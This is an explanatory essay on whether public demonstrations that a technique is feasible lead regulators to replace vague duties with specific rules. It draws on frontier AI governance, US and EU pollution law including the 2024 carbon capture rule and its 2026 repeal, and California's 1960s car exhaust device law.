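# How working technical alternatives make AI regulation possible

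## The claim, step by step, and the terms it uses

A government worried about dangerous capabilities in an AI model, such as the ability to break into computers, can write the developer's duty in two ways. It can impose a broad duty that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", where "frontier" means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable now in existence. Or it can impose a narrow duty to test every such system for dangerous capabilities before release, following a named protocol. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives both versions as illustrations; neither comes from a statute. A developer can meet the broad duty in many ways and can argue at length about whether it has done so, whereas an inspector can check compliance with the narrow duty by asking for the test results.

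Regulators often settle for the broad duty or postpone the narrow one. A common explanation is that nobody has shown that companies can meet a stricter duty at a bearable cost. If so, engineers could strongly influence the law by carrying out a feasibility demonstration, which is a public test showing that a technique works under stated conditions and at a stated cost. Regulators would then have grounds to replace the broad duty with a narrow one. People have made the same argument about factory pollution, car exhausts and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. There are decades of records to check it against in those cases, but only a few years of them for AI.

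### Principles, rules and who writes them

A principle states a duty as a goal and lets the company choose the method and the level. A rule specifies a method, a measurable level or a test. In an example from Schuett and colleagues, "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle and a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. Most real duties fall somewhere in between, and one statute can combine a precise rule on what companies must report with a vague principle on what they must prevent.

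A design standard is a rule that requires a particular technique. An example is "Models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback", a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards answers they prefer. A performance standard is a rule that requires a measurable result and leaves the choice of technique open. It might require a model to withstand 95 of every 100 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the model's restrictions) in a named test. A rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities before release is neither kind of standard, because it requires a measurement but sets no level to reach.

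The choice between design and performance matters most while techniques are changing. Schuett and colleagues observed in 2024 that much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests had relied on human feedback, while newer research suggested that acting directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A law that required the older technique would have bound every developer to it. Schuett and colleagues would rather have standards bodies set objectives, such as a level of robustness to jailbreaks, and leave the practices to developers.

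Performance standards belong with rules rather than principles, because an inspector can measure compliance with a duty to withstand 95 attacks in 100, but not with a duty to be "secure". Some scholars nonetheless use "performance-based regulation" as another name for regulation by principle, because both leave the method open.

Three kinds of body write these duties. Legislatures pass statutes, such as an Act of Congress or the EU's AI Act of 2024. Regulators issue administrative rules. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write technical specifications that companies may follow or ignore. Each level adds detail to the one above it. A voluntary standard can still carry legal weight. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body gets a "presumption of conformity",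 which means the authorities presume that it has complied with the law itself. A demonstration may therefore have its effect in a standards committee years after parliament votes, and anyone who reads only the statute will miss it.

Rules give companies certainty and cost less to enforce, but they date quickly and encourage companies to tick boxes or cheat, as in the Volkswagen diesel scandal that Schuett and colleagues cite. Principles last longer, but they cost more to enforce and leave the judgement to companies whose interests differ from the public's. *From Principles to Rules* recommended that regulators of frontier AI begin mostly with principles, supervise companies closely, build up their own expertise, and move towards rules as good practice emerged. US nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, from detailed requirements towards principles, starting in the 1990s. The requirements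 had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators found them too burdensome.

### What "feasible" can mean

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data and acquires most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, further training shapes how it behaves. A safeguard is any measure, in training or deployment, meant to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse. For example, a developer might remove dangerous documents from the pretraining data, fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, or run a second model that screens questions and answers.

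Safeguards usually need computation of their own. Compute overhead expresses the extra as a percentage of the computation used without the safeguard:

overhead = 100 × (computation with the safeguard − computation without it) ÷ computation without it

If a service needs 1,000 processor-hours to answer a day's questions, and 1,100 once a screening model runs alongside, the overhead is 10%.

In arguments about regulation, "feasible" can mean that something is technically possible, that companies can afford it, or that an inspector can check it. People switch between these meanings, often without noticing.

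Technical possibility is the narrowest of these. It can be lacking, as with tamper-proof watermarks. Watermarks are hidden signatures in AI-generated text or images, and in 2024 Schuett and colleagues judged them still somewhat unreliable, partly because they did not consistently survive tampering. Companies could not have met a mandate for tamper-proof watermarks at the time, however much they spent.

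Whether a safeguard is affordable depends on who pays and what counts as a cost. Compute overhead is the easiest cost to state, but delay and lost usefulness also count, for instance when a safeguard makes the model refuse harmless questions. A 10% overhead may be trivial for one company and take another's whole profit margin. Legal tests based on the "best available technology", which set the required level by what the best existing techniques achieve, tend to cover both possibility and cost in one phrase.

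Checking is the meaning that engineers most easily forget. To find out what a model can do, a tester has to draw out its abilities with well-chosen prompts, software tools and sometimes extra training, a process known as elicitation. Schuett and colleagues point out that developers have stronger staff for this and know which techniques work on their own models. An outside tester may therefore draw out less of a model's ability than the developer would. If a law required companies to keep some dangerous ability below a threshold, they might be able to comply cheaply, but no inspector could tell whether they had.

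### The five premises

The claim that a demonstration leads to better regulation is a chain, and every link has to hold:

1. Doubt about feasibility, and not something else, is holding the rule back.
2. A demonstration removes the doubt.
3. Lawmakers respond with a specific rule.
4. The rule survives courts, lobbying and changes of government.
5. The rule reduces harm more than the vague duty did.

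The five premises could each be likely and still be unlikely to all hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five held would be about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The first premise is open to some doubt. Schuett and colleagues hardly mention cost when they explain why most duties on frontier AI should start out vague. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that it is often unclear what behaviour would reduce them, and that most of the expertise sits inside the companies. One example is the duty to screen training data for material that could give a model dangerous abilities. They would keep this duty abstract because nobody yet understands the full range of risks that a dataset can pose. A cheap filter would not provide that understanding, although an experiment showing which data produce which abilities might. There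 is also evidence that lawmakers sometimes act despite doubt. *Position* (2024), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes a gap between the technical foundations that regulation assumes and those that exist. Where there is such a gap, governments have regulated without a working method.

For the second premise, who ran the test matters a lot. A developer that tests its own safeguard on its own model can show that the safeguard is possible, but a regulator may still not know what it would cost other companies or how to inspect it.

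Even a convinced regulator might not write a rule, because it might conclude that companies will now adopt the technique anyway. Schuett and colleagues name three conditions that would favour a more rule-heavy approach: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can specify them, people outside the leading developers can innovate on safety about as well as those inside, and legal certainty is a central aim. A demonstration helps establish that adequate measures exist, but it does much less to establish the rest.

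The companies that hold the technical knowledge also play a large part in what happens afterwards. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of research on how issues become law, reports work by Khanal and colleagues that calls the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". By that account, they influence which problems governments notice, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. Such a company can help a rule pass or gradually weaken it.

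People tend to take the fifth premise for granted. Volkswagen's cars met a specific, measurable emissions limit in the test but exceeded it on the road.

### Why workable ideas last, and what else might explain the rules

The best-known account of why feasibility matters in politics is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less separately, rather than an orderly process in which officials notice a problem, commission options and choose the best. In the first stream, problems gain and lose attention. In the second, specialists develop proposals. The third is politics, which covers elections, interest groups and the national mood. Major change becomes likely when the three meet during a short "window of opportunity".

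Attention shifts faster than specialists can develop a solution, so the solution usually has to exist beforehand. Researchers, congressional staff and lobbyists criticise and recombine proposals, sometimes for years, in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, list the criteria that decide which proposals last. The first is technical feasibility ("will it work if implemented?"). The specialists must also find the idea compatible with their values, expect its costs to be tolerable, and think that the public and elected politicians could accept it. Expensive ideas often survive in "slimmed down" versions, so on this view an expensive demonstration might produce a weaker rule instead of none.

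Kingdon's list covers possibility and cost. It has no separate entry for whether an inspector can check compliance, though "will it work" could be read broadly to include that.

It is less clear how much a working solution can do by itself. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, insist that windows open only in the problem stream or the political stream, so a crisis, a worsening statistic or a new government can open one, but a finished proposal in the policy stream cannot. Yet Cairney and Zahariadis conclude from the same theory that sustained attention to a problem may arise only once policymakers know that a solution exists. The two claims are just about compatible, since a demonstration would not start the political process but could keep politicians from dropping a subject they would otherwise find hopeless.

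Kingdon's scheme is better at organising an account of policy change than at predicting change. Cairney and Zahariadis call it a "flexible metaphor" and ask whether anyone can identify the causal effect of its parts. In Signé's summary, their attempt to make it testable includes "demonstrated technical feasibility" among the conditions for success, along with fit with prevailing values and acceptable cost to the budget. We can't infer from this hypothesis how often feasibility was the missing condition.

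Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, makes the bolder argument that the bottlenecks in governing AI are often technical, and that two kinds of technical progress, better measurement and falling costs, have repeatedly driven governance in other fields. The example for measurement is methane, which oil and gas operations leaked in huge amounts until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space and traceable to particular operators. According to Steinhardt, companies now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the EU later required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels.

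Milk illustrates the role of cost. Subsidised depots showed there was a market for pasteurised milk, commercial investment then brought the price down, and safe milk became the normal product. Mandatory pasteurisation followed and sharply reduced outbreaks of typhoid. Steinhardt wants similar progress in AI oversight. A single suite of tests can take months of skilled labour, and companies resist outside audits that might expose their trade secrets.

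The two examples support different parts of the chain. Methane imaging made it possible to check compliance with a duty. Pasteurisation was already technically possible, and the depots and later investors made it affordable. Both examples were picked because governance did follow, so they don't show how often somebody built the instrument or cut the cost and no law came. Steinhardt grants that politics matters too, but believes voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI, which is another form of premise 1.

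Two rival views could explain the same laws. The first is that rules create the technology. Governments set a level and a date before any technique is known to meet them, and industry then invents what it needs. This is technology-forcing regulation, as opposed to technology-following regulation, which waits for the technique. The second view is that incidents and politics decide, and lawmakers take up whatever measure is available after a disaster or an election. A demonstration that a technique works would be unnecessary under the first view and insufficient under the second. Birkland's research, which Signé reviews, found that crises do not automatically create an opportunity for policy change, and that much depends on how clear the causes are and whether organised groups are ready to push for action.

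## What the law accepts as an available or demonstrated technology

Pollution statutes specify in some detail how much proof a regulator needs before it can require a cleaner technique. Starting in the 1970s, the US Congress and later the EU told agencies to base many limits on what technology can achieve. The statutes differ on whose performance counts, how much weight cost carries and how far an agency may extrapolate from a few plants. Some allow a stricter limit based on a single pilot plant, while others require a sizeable part of the industry to reach that level first.

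### Two tiers for water pollution

The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national discharge limits for each industry. Factories had to meet the lower tier of limits, based on the "best practicable control technology currently available" (BPT), by 1977. EPA usually bases BPT on the average performance of the better plants in an industry, and it must compare the technology's total cost with the pollution it removes.

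The higher tier is "best available technology economically achievable", the version of BAT in US water law, which applies mainly to toxic pollutants. EPA must consider whether the industry can bear the cost, but it need not weigh the cost against the benefits. EPA can also rely on less evidence. In *Kennecott v. EPA* (1985), a federal appeals court said the agency could look past the average plant to "the pilot plant which acts as a beacon to show what is possible". The agency may also use a technique from another industry if it can explain why the technique would transfer.

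To set a numerical limit, EPA collects measurements from plants that run the chosen technique well and calculates their long-term average. No treatment system performs equally well every day, so the agency then multiplies the average by a variability factor. Suppose the average is 10 milligrams of a pollutant per litre, 99% of daily readings fall below three times that, and 95% of monthly averages fall below one and a half times. The limits would be 30 milligrams per litre on any one day and 15 as a monthly average. A factory can use any technique to meet these limits, so they are a performance standard, even though EPA derived them from a particular technique.

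### "Adequately demonstrated" under section 111

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act covers air pollution from categories of industrial plant. EPA must identify the "best system of emission reduction" that it finds "adequately demonstrated", taking into account cost, energy needs and other effects on health and the environment. It then works out how much that system would cut plants' emissions, and this reduction becomes the standard. EPA sets the standards for new plants directly. For existing plants it issues guidelines, and the states write plans to carry them out.

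Congress did not define "adequately demonstrated", so the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has supplied most of the meaning:

- In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the court let EPA consider "what may fairly be projected for the regulated future", but ruled out a "crystal ball" inquiry.
- *Essex Chemical v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) gave the usual definition. The system must be reasonably reliable and reasonably efficient, without being "exorbitantly costly". Plants need not already achieve the level routinely, but it can't be purely theoretical or experimental.
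- In *National Lime Association v. EPA* (1980) the court sent a standard for lime kilns back to the agency, which had not shown that the plants it tested were representative of the industry.
- *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) allowed EPA to count on future improvements in design and operation, provided that substantial evidence supports them.
- *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999) allowed it to fill gaps in the data by reasonable extrapolation, in that case from power station boilers to industrial ones.

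These decisions leave the agency a lot of discretion. Lawyers can use the same data to attack a standard, citing *National Lime* to argue that the test plants were untypical, or to defend it, citing *Lignite Energy* to argue that the extrapolation was reasonable.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court limited what kind of "system" EPA may choose, holding that the agency could not base a standard on moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. Since then, EPA has had to look for measures that a plant can apply to itself.

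### The best-performing 12 percent

For toxic air pollutants, Congress left much less to EPA's judgement. Under section 112 of the same act, the limit for existing plants can be no weaker than the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of the plants for which EPA has data. In a category of fewer than 30 plants, EPA uses the best five instead. For new plants, the minimum is what the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice. EPA cannot relax these minimums, known as floors, because of cost. It can consider cost only when deciding whether to set a limit stricter than the floor.

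The calculation still needs statistics, because a plant that averages exactly the floor would exceed it about half the time. EPA therefore uses an "upper prediction limit", which in its simplest form is:

limit = mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here *n* is the number of test results from the best performers, *s* is their standard deviation, *m* is the number of test runs averaged in a compliance check, and *t* is the value from a standard statistical table that gives 99% confidence. For example, suppose a category has 100 plants with one test result each. If the best 12 average 2.0 units with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a compliance check averages three runs, then *t* is about 2.72 and the allowance for variability raises the limit from 2.0 to about 2.9 units.

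This test treats a demonstration very differently than section 111 does. A single excellent plant can set the floor for every new plant in its category, but it moves the floor for a large group of existing plants only slightly. A technique has little effect on existing plants until a good part of the top 12 percent has installed it.

The floor also seems harder to undo than a limit set at the agency's discretion. In 2012 EPA used the floor to limit existing coal plants to 0.030 pounds of fine particulate per million British thermal units of fuel energy. The particulate serves as a surrogate for toxic metals other than mercury, which are harder to measure individually. In 2024 the agency cut the limit to 0.010 under a separate, discretionary power to review standards as control technology develops. EPA (2026) reversed that revision in February 2026, less than two years later, and restored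 the older limit.

### How the EU gets from plant data to a binding range

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 also relies on "best available techniques". It counts a technique as available if it has been developed on a scale that allows the industry to use it under economically and technically viable conditions. The technique need not be in use in the country concerned, as long as operators can reasonably get access to it.

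A bureau in Seville, part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, runs the process. It sends selected plants detailed questionnaires about their emissions, equipment and operating conditions. A working group of national officials, companies, environmental organisations and Commission staff compares the answers and drafts a reference document for the industry. The most important chapter, the "BAT conclusions", lists the accepted techniques and the range of emissions that plants achieve with them under normal operation. National governments vote on the conclusions, and the Commission adopts them as a binding decision. Permit authorities then have four years to make existing plants comply.

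For sulphur dioxide from large existing coal plants that burn pulverised fuel, the range is 10 to 130 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust as a yearly average. The working group debates which plants are good examples and why some emit more than others, and the bureau proposes a range without using a formula like the 12 percent rule. Authorities could once set permits at the lenient end, but a 2024 amendment requires them to choose the strictest level the plant can achieve within the range. They can still grant exceptions where local conditions would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit.

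In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the decision that contained the limits for large combustion plants. The data behind the limits was good, but the Commission had applied the wrong voting rules when governments approved the decision. The court kept the limits in force for up to a year, and the Commission adopted them again that November.

A process built on data from running plants tends to miss techniques that few plants have tried. The 2024 amendment therefore created the Innovation Centre for Industrial Transformation and Emissions (INCITE), also in Seville, to look for them. INCITE screens candidates by technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to 9, where the technology has been proven in normal operation. It looks for techniques at about level 6 to 7 or above. At level 6 the technology has been demonstrated in conditions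 resembling its intended use, and at level 7 a prototype has worked in the real operating environment. The centre's 2026 report covered 563 demonstrators, which are installations built to show that a technique works outside the laboratory.

Reaching level 7 brings a technique to the attention of the people who write the reference documents, but it does not create a duty for anyone. The working group still needs emissions data and evidence that the industry can afford the technique, and a prototype may not have run long enough to provide either.

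The Commission drew a similar line for AI. In 2023 it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the AI Act, which uses the phrase "state of the art" in some of its duties. The request defined the phrase as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and accepted as good practice. Under the request, the state of the art does not necessarily include the latest research that is still experimental or technologically immature.

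So a safety method that has worked only once, in one research paper, would probably not qualify. Companies also have some influence over the standard, because practitioners must accept a method as good practice and are unlikely to accept one that no developer uses. US water law more readily accepts a technology that has only a single early adopter.

| Test | Whose performance counts | Role of cost | What the regulator gets |
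|---|---|---|---|
| BPT (US water) | Average of the better plants | Weighed against the pollution removed | Daily and monthly limits |
| BAT (US water) | Best plant, possibly a pilot plant | Industry must be able to bear it | Daily and monthly limits |
| Section 111 (US air) | Any "adequately demonstrated" system, with reasonable extrapolation | Must be reasonable | Emission rate |
| Section 112 floor (US air, existing plants) | Best 12 percent, or best five in a small category | None | Minimum stringency |
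| BAT (EU) | Well-performing plants chosen by a working group | Technique must be economically viable | Binding range |
| "State of the art" (EU AI standards) | Accepted good practice | Not mentioned in the definition | Guidance for standards committees |

### Carbon capture at power plants

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) has been the hardest recent technology to judge under the section 111 test. In the usual design, a plant passes its exhaust through a liquid solvent that absorbs carbon dioxide. Heating the solvent releases the gas, which the operator compresses, sends through a pipeline and injects deep underground.

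In April 2024 EPA chose CCS with 90 percent capture as the best system for two groups of plants: existing coal plants that intended to run beyond 2038, and new gas plants that would run for much of the year. Both had until January 2032 to comply. *EPA's Final CO2 Standards for the Power Sector* (Jenks and Dewey, 2024) explains how the agency reached its numbers. For the coal plants, 90 percent capture became a required cut of 88.4 percent in emissions per megawatt-hour. The second figure is lower because the capture equipment uses steam that would otherwise generate electricity. If output falls by about 14 percent, emissions per megawatt-hour fall by 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.86, or roughly 88.4 percent. A plant that had emitted 2,000 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would have had to cut that to about 232.

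Cost shaped the rule as much as technical feasibility did. A coal plant due to close before 2039 would have too few years to pay off carbon capture equipment, so EPA based the standard for those plants on burning 40 percent natural gas, which cuts the emission rate by only 16 percent. Plants closing before 2032 were exempt. For plants that had to meet the capture-based standard, EPA counted on a federal tax credit that pays for stored carbon dioxide during the first 12 years of operation. Jenks and Dewey note that the agency said the credit covered a significant portion of the cost.

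EPA's evidence came from a few plants. The most important was Boundary Dam Unit 3 in Saskatchewan, a 110-megawatt coal unit fitted in 2014 with a system designed to capture 90 percent of its carbon dioxide. Petra Nova in Texas captured about 92 percent of the carbon dioxide from a side stream of exhaust equivalent to 240 megawatts of a much larger coal unit. Plant Barry in Alabama had captured carbon dioxide from a smaller side stream of 25 megawatts. The evidence for gas came from a plant in Bellingham, Massachusetts, which captured 85 to 95 percent of the carbon dioxide from a 40-megawatt side stream between 1991 and 2005.

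Opponents made several complaints about this record. One was about duration, since Boundary Dam had broken down repeatedly, its operator had often treated only part of the exhaust, and over whole years it had captured well under 90 percent of the unit's emissions. Another was about size, since the other three projects had treated side streams and never the full exhaust of a large plant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in its comments on the later repeal that capture at 90 percent had not been adequately demonstrated "at scale" and that plants could not achieve the resulting standards.

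Another objection concerned federal subsidies. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 bars EPA from finding a technology adequately demonstrated solely because a project subsidised under that act used it. Petra Nova and Plant Barry had received federal money, so EPA used them to corroborate the Canadian evidence. An engineer would learn as much from a subsidised plant as from any other, but the law limits its use as evidence, presumably because ordinary companies may not be able to afford a technique that needs a grant.

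On duration, EPA argued that the faults at Boundary Dam were fixable. Jenks and Dewey report that the agency identified "minor technological improvements" that other plants could adopt. *Sierra Club v. Costle* supports this kind of reasoning, but it left the central finding resting on the expected performance of an improved Boundary Dam that nobody had built.

West Virginia, 24 other states and several industry groups sued in May 2024. That July the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rule, finding that the challengers had not shown they were likely to win on whether CCS was adequately demonstrated. The Supreme Court declined to suspend it in October, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the challengers had a strong chance of winning at least some of their claims. The D.C. Circuit heard argument in December and put the case on hold in 2025 so the new administration could reconsider the rule.

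### The repeal

In June 2025, the EPA proposed two routes to repeal (EPA, 2025). Its main proposal was to find that greenhouse gases from power plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution, which would have removed the basis for regulating those gases at all. The narrower alternative mainly covered the standards based on CCS. According to Harvard EELP (2025), an environmental law programme, the argument for this alternative was that CCS and burning gas alongside coal were not "adequately demonstrated".

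On 14 September 2026 EPA took the narrower route and repealed the guidelines for existing coal, oil and gas steam plants, along with the capture-based standards for heavily modified coal units and for new gas plants that run most of the time. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the basis in *Environmental Protection Agency* as a re-evaluation of the best system of emission reduction. EPA's fact sheet (2026) says the 2024 requirements relied on technology "not available at the scale and pace required", with unreasonable costs and unrealistic timelines. *Rescission Of Carbon Emissions Standards For Power Plants* (Menton, 2026), a blog post in favour of the repeal, quotes the agency as finding that 90 percent capture was not adequately demonstrated, that its costs were not reasonable and that plants could not achieve the emission limit.

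EPA did not need new test results to reverse its conclusion on cost. In 2024 it treated the tax credit as lowering the plant owner's cost of CCS, and in 2026 it listed the tax credits that the government would no longer have to pay among the savings from repeal. Both treatments are defensible, because the credit shifts part of the owner's cost to taxpayers. The totals also differ because they cover different things. The 2024 rule was estimated to bring $320 billion to $370 billion in net climate and health benefits, whereas the fact sheet on the repeal puts the savings at up to $310 billion and lists compliance costs, electricity prices and the tax credits.

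Environmental and health groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on 17 September, the day it was published. They argue that EPA abandoned required limits without replacing them, according to Jones (2026) in *EPA Power Repeal Faces Health Group Lawsuit*. A coalition of states and cities followed on 1 October, with 21 states taking part by the count in Sorg (2026), *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*. The court had not ruled by 3 November, as Jones (2026) reported in *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*, and the repeal was due to take effect on 16 November.

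The challengers have some legal grounds. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency may change its policy, but it must give a fuller explanation when its new findings contradict the facts behind the old one. E&E News' *EPA's power plant repeal could leave some rules in place* reported before the final decision that EPA had done no new modelling for its proposal, which some lawyers saw as a weakness if the repeal rested on feasibility alone. If the final version contains substantial new analysis, challengers could argue instead that the public had no chance to comment on it.

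EPA's position on the technology is also awkward. A 2015 standard still requires new coal plants to meet a limit based on partial carbon capture. The agency has proposed repealing that too, but for now it disputes that 90 percent capture works while keeping a rule that assumes a lower rate does. SEJ's *Trump's Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute* (2026) adds that in the litigation the administration will probably criticise a technology it has promoted and subsidised at other times.

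### What changed between the two findings

Premise 4 of the argument was that a rule, once written, survives courts, lobbying and changes of government. This rule lasted less than two and a half years and ended before its 2032 deadline for installing capture equipment.

The physical evidence changed little in that time. Boundary Dam, Petra Nova, Plant Barry and Bellingham had produced most of their results before 2024, and the main facts are not in serious dispute. Solvents can remove about 90 percent of the carbon dioxide from the exhaust that passes through them, but no large power plant had treated all its exhaust at that rate year after year.

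The disagreement is over what the law requires someone to infer from those facts. A longer trial at full size could show whether results from a side stream carry over to a whole plant, which is partly an engineering question. How reliable a system must be to count as "adequately" demonstrated, and whether to judge its cost before or after a subsidy, are legal judgements. "Scale and pace" concerns how fast an entire industry could build capture plants and pipelines, which no trial at a single site can settle.

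Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), argued that EPA's proposed repeal unlawfully introduced a new standard for adequate demonstration, and that EPA did not even question whether companies could transport and store the gas. Comments published by the California Attorney General also defended the 2024 systems as demonstrated and reasonable in cost. They have a point about the case law, since *Essex Chemical* did not require routine use across an industry. But the 2024 rule also set a 2032 deadline, and it is hard to see how EPA could judge that deadline without asking whether the equipment and pipelines could be ready by then.

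The 2024 finding went somewhat beyond the evidence, and a full-size plant with several years at 90 percent capture would have made the 2026 finding much harder to justify, so the reversal doesn't prove that demonstrations are irrelevant. The rule also had little support in the industry it covered. *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported the repeal of the capture-based standards. The deadline was still years away, so few companies had spent money on compliance that they might have wanted a rule to protect. Car makers have sometimes had such investments to protect.

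Alongside the repeal, EPA proposed to remove every remaining greenhouse gas standard for power plants, arguing that Congress never gave it authority under section 111 to regulate their emissions on the basis of global climate change. If the courts accept that reading, how well a capture plant performs will not affect what EPA can require under that section.

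## Car emission rules that waited for technology and rules that did not

American lawmakers tried two opposite ways of regulating car exhaust before anyone had a finished technique for cleaning it. California passed a law in 1960 that would require exhaust controls only after the state had tested and approved working equipment. In 1970, Congress set limits and a deadline before any carmaker knew how to meet them. These laws are the standard examples of technology-following and technology-forcing regulation. Miller and Solomon (2009), in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, treat the first approach as a failure that pushed regulators towards the second. Both authors worked for an association of north-eastern state air agencies, so their preference for strict rules is unsurprising, but official records from the time confirm most of the events they describe.

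### California's two-device law

Smog became a serious problem in Los Angeles in the 1940s. By the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit had shown that it formed when sunlight acted on nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, both of which cars emitted. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a member of the county's governing board, asked the county's lawyer whether it could require control devices on new cars. The lawyer replied that such a requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until someone had perfected a suitable device and put it on sale, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Here an official named doubt about feasibility as the legal obstacle, though such doubt is often hard to separate from other reasons for inaction.

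In 1959 the state legislature told the Department of Public Health to set exhaust limits compatible with public health, and that December the department chose 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. According to figures in *Before the Muskie Act*, a detailed history on the motoring website Ate Up With Motor, those limits were 80 and 60 percent below the averages for cars without controls. The limits had no legal force yet. A second law, in 1960, created the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to test devices against them, and made controls compulsory on most new cars one year after the Board had certified two devices.

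Under this arrangement, the health department set the level of the limits, and technology determined only when they took effect. Pollution laws based on best available technology instead set the level according to how well existing plants perform. California could set strict limits from the start, but they would not take effect until someone brought the Board a second device.

Miller and Solomon explain the requirement for two certified devices as a precaution against monopoly, since the maker of a single device could have charged what it liked for something every buyer of a new car needed. California's Attorney General put more weight on research, in an opinion that Kennedy and Weekes reproduce in *Control of Automobile Emissions*. The Attorney General thought that two companies making the same device would not satisfy the law, because their versions would probably cost about the same and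 the legislature had wanted to encourage research when some 44 devices were in development.

Opponents of requiring a second device thought one good device was enough. They argued that if officials had held back the Salk vaccine until someone developed a competitor, polio would have crippled many more children. The legislature later partly relented, letting a single device trigger the mandate if it cost no more than $65, needed no more than $15 of maintenance a year and lasted at least 50,000 miles, provided that the patent holder licensed other companies to make it.

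Before certifying a device that met the exhaust limits, the Board also had to consider the cost of the device and its installation, its durability, and how easily someone could check that it was working. Miller and Solomon add that the Board looked at whether the manufacturer was financially stable and could supply enough devices for most cars. The criteria therefore covered all three senses of feasibility: technical possibility, cost and ease of checking.

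The Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961) shows that the Board's members were unsure how to apply the criteria. They declined to name a maximum price, because an expensive device that lasted five years might be better value than a cheap one that lasted a year. They planned to reject any device that stayed effective for less than a year. They also hoped to certify more than two devices early on, so that competition would bring prices down. The Board did no development work and used its tests to confirm the data that manufacturers submitted.

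The law gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their progress. Miller and Solomon point out that a carmaker admitting it had a working system would bring the requirement closer, so it was better off waiting for other companies to trigger the law.

### Four devices and a change of plan

On 10 March 1964 the carmakers' trade association announced that its members aimed to meet California's limits from the 1967 model year. According to Miller and Solomon, the companies said they could not do so earlier. But engineering was not the only constraint. Chrysler had concluded in 1962 that it could meet the limits by adjusting the engine, and had applied for certification in 1963. Ate Up With Motor also quotes an internal memorandum from the day before the announcement that describes an objective of "holding the line" until the 1967 models.

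Companies from outside the car industry upset this timetable. On 17 June 1964 the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board certified four exhaust devices, each from a pair of firms. The firms included parts makers, chemical companies and an oil technology company. Three of the devices were catalytic converters, which pass exhaust gas over a material that helps hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide combine with oxygen instead of leaving the tailpipe. The fourth, from American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy, burned the gases with a flame. The Board's *Resolutions Index* records that all four met the limits. Commercial Motor's July 1964 trade report, *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California*, gave manufacturers' estimates of an installed cost of about £18 to £43, or roughly $50 to $120 at the exchange rate then.

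The law needed two certificates and now had four, so exhaust controls became compulsory for 1966 models, a year before the carmakers' target.

The evidence behind those certificates had large gaps. The Board's staff recommended the flame device even though they lacked adequate data on its life beyond 12,000 miles, had seen no full servicing plan beyond the first year and did not know exactly what it would cost motorists. They also relied heavily on the applicant and the carmakers to scale up production and correct slight malfunctions. Their report appears in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which the carmakers' lawyers compiled for a lawsuit by the state of Washington and others. The lawyers had an interest in making the outside devices look poor, but the Board's own staff wrote the report. EPA took a similar step sixty years later when it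 based a carbon capture standard on an improved version of the Boundary Dam plant.

The carmakers changed their plans within two months. On 12 August, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors told the Board that they would meet the limits on most 1966 models with their own systems. Chrysler would use a leaner fuel mixture and different ignition timing. The other three would add a pump that blew fresh air into the exhaust ports, where the gases were still hot enough for the remaining fuel and carbon monoxide to burn. The Board congratulated all four companies the same day. It later exempted about 2 percent of 1966 vehicles, mainly because there was no practical way to control their emissions.

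The four certificates brought the rule forward by one model year compared with the carmakers' public target. The real gain may have been larger, because the carmakers might have missed that target. The certificates worked because the law attached a consequence to them. No carmaker adopted an outside design, so the effect did not come from teaching the carmakers anything.

### The firms that triggered the rule

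None of the four devices ever went onto a new production car. Time's *Autos* reported that the independent manufacturers had spent about $20 million developing them.

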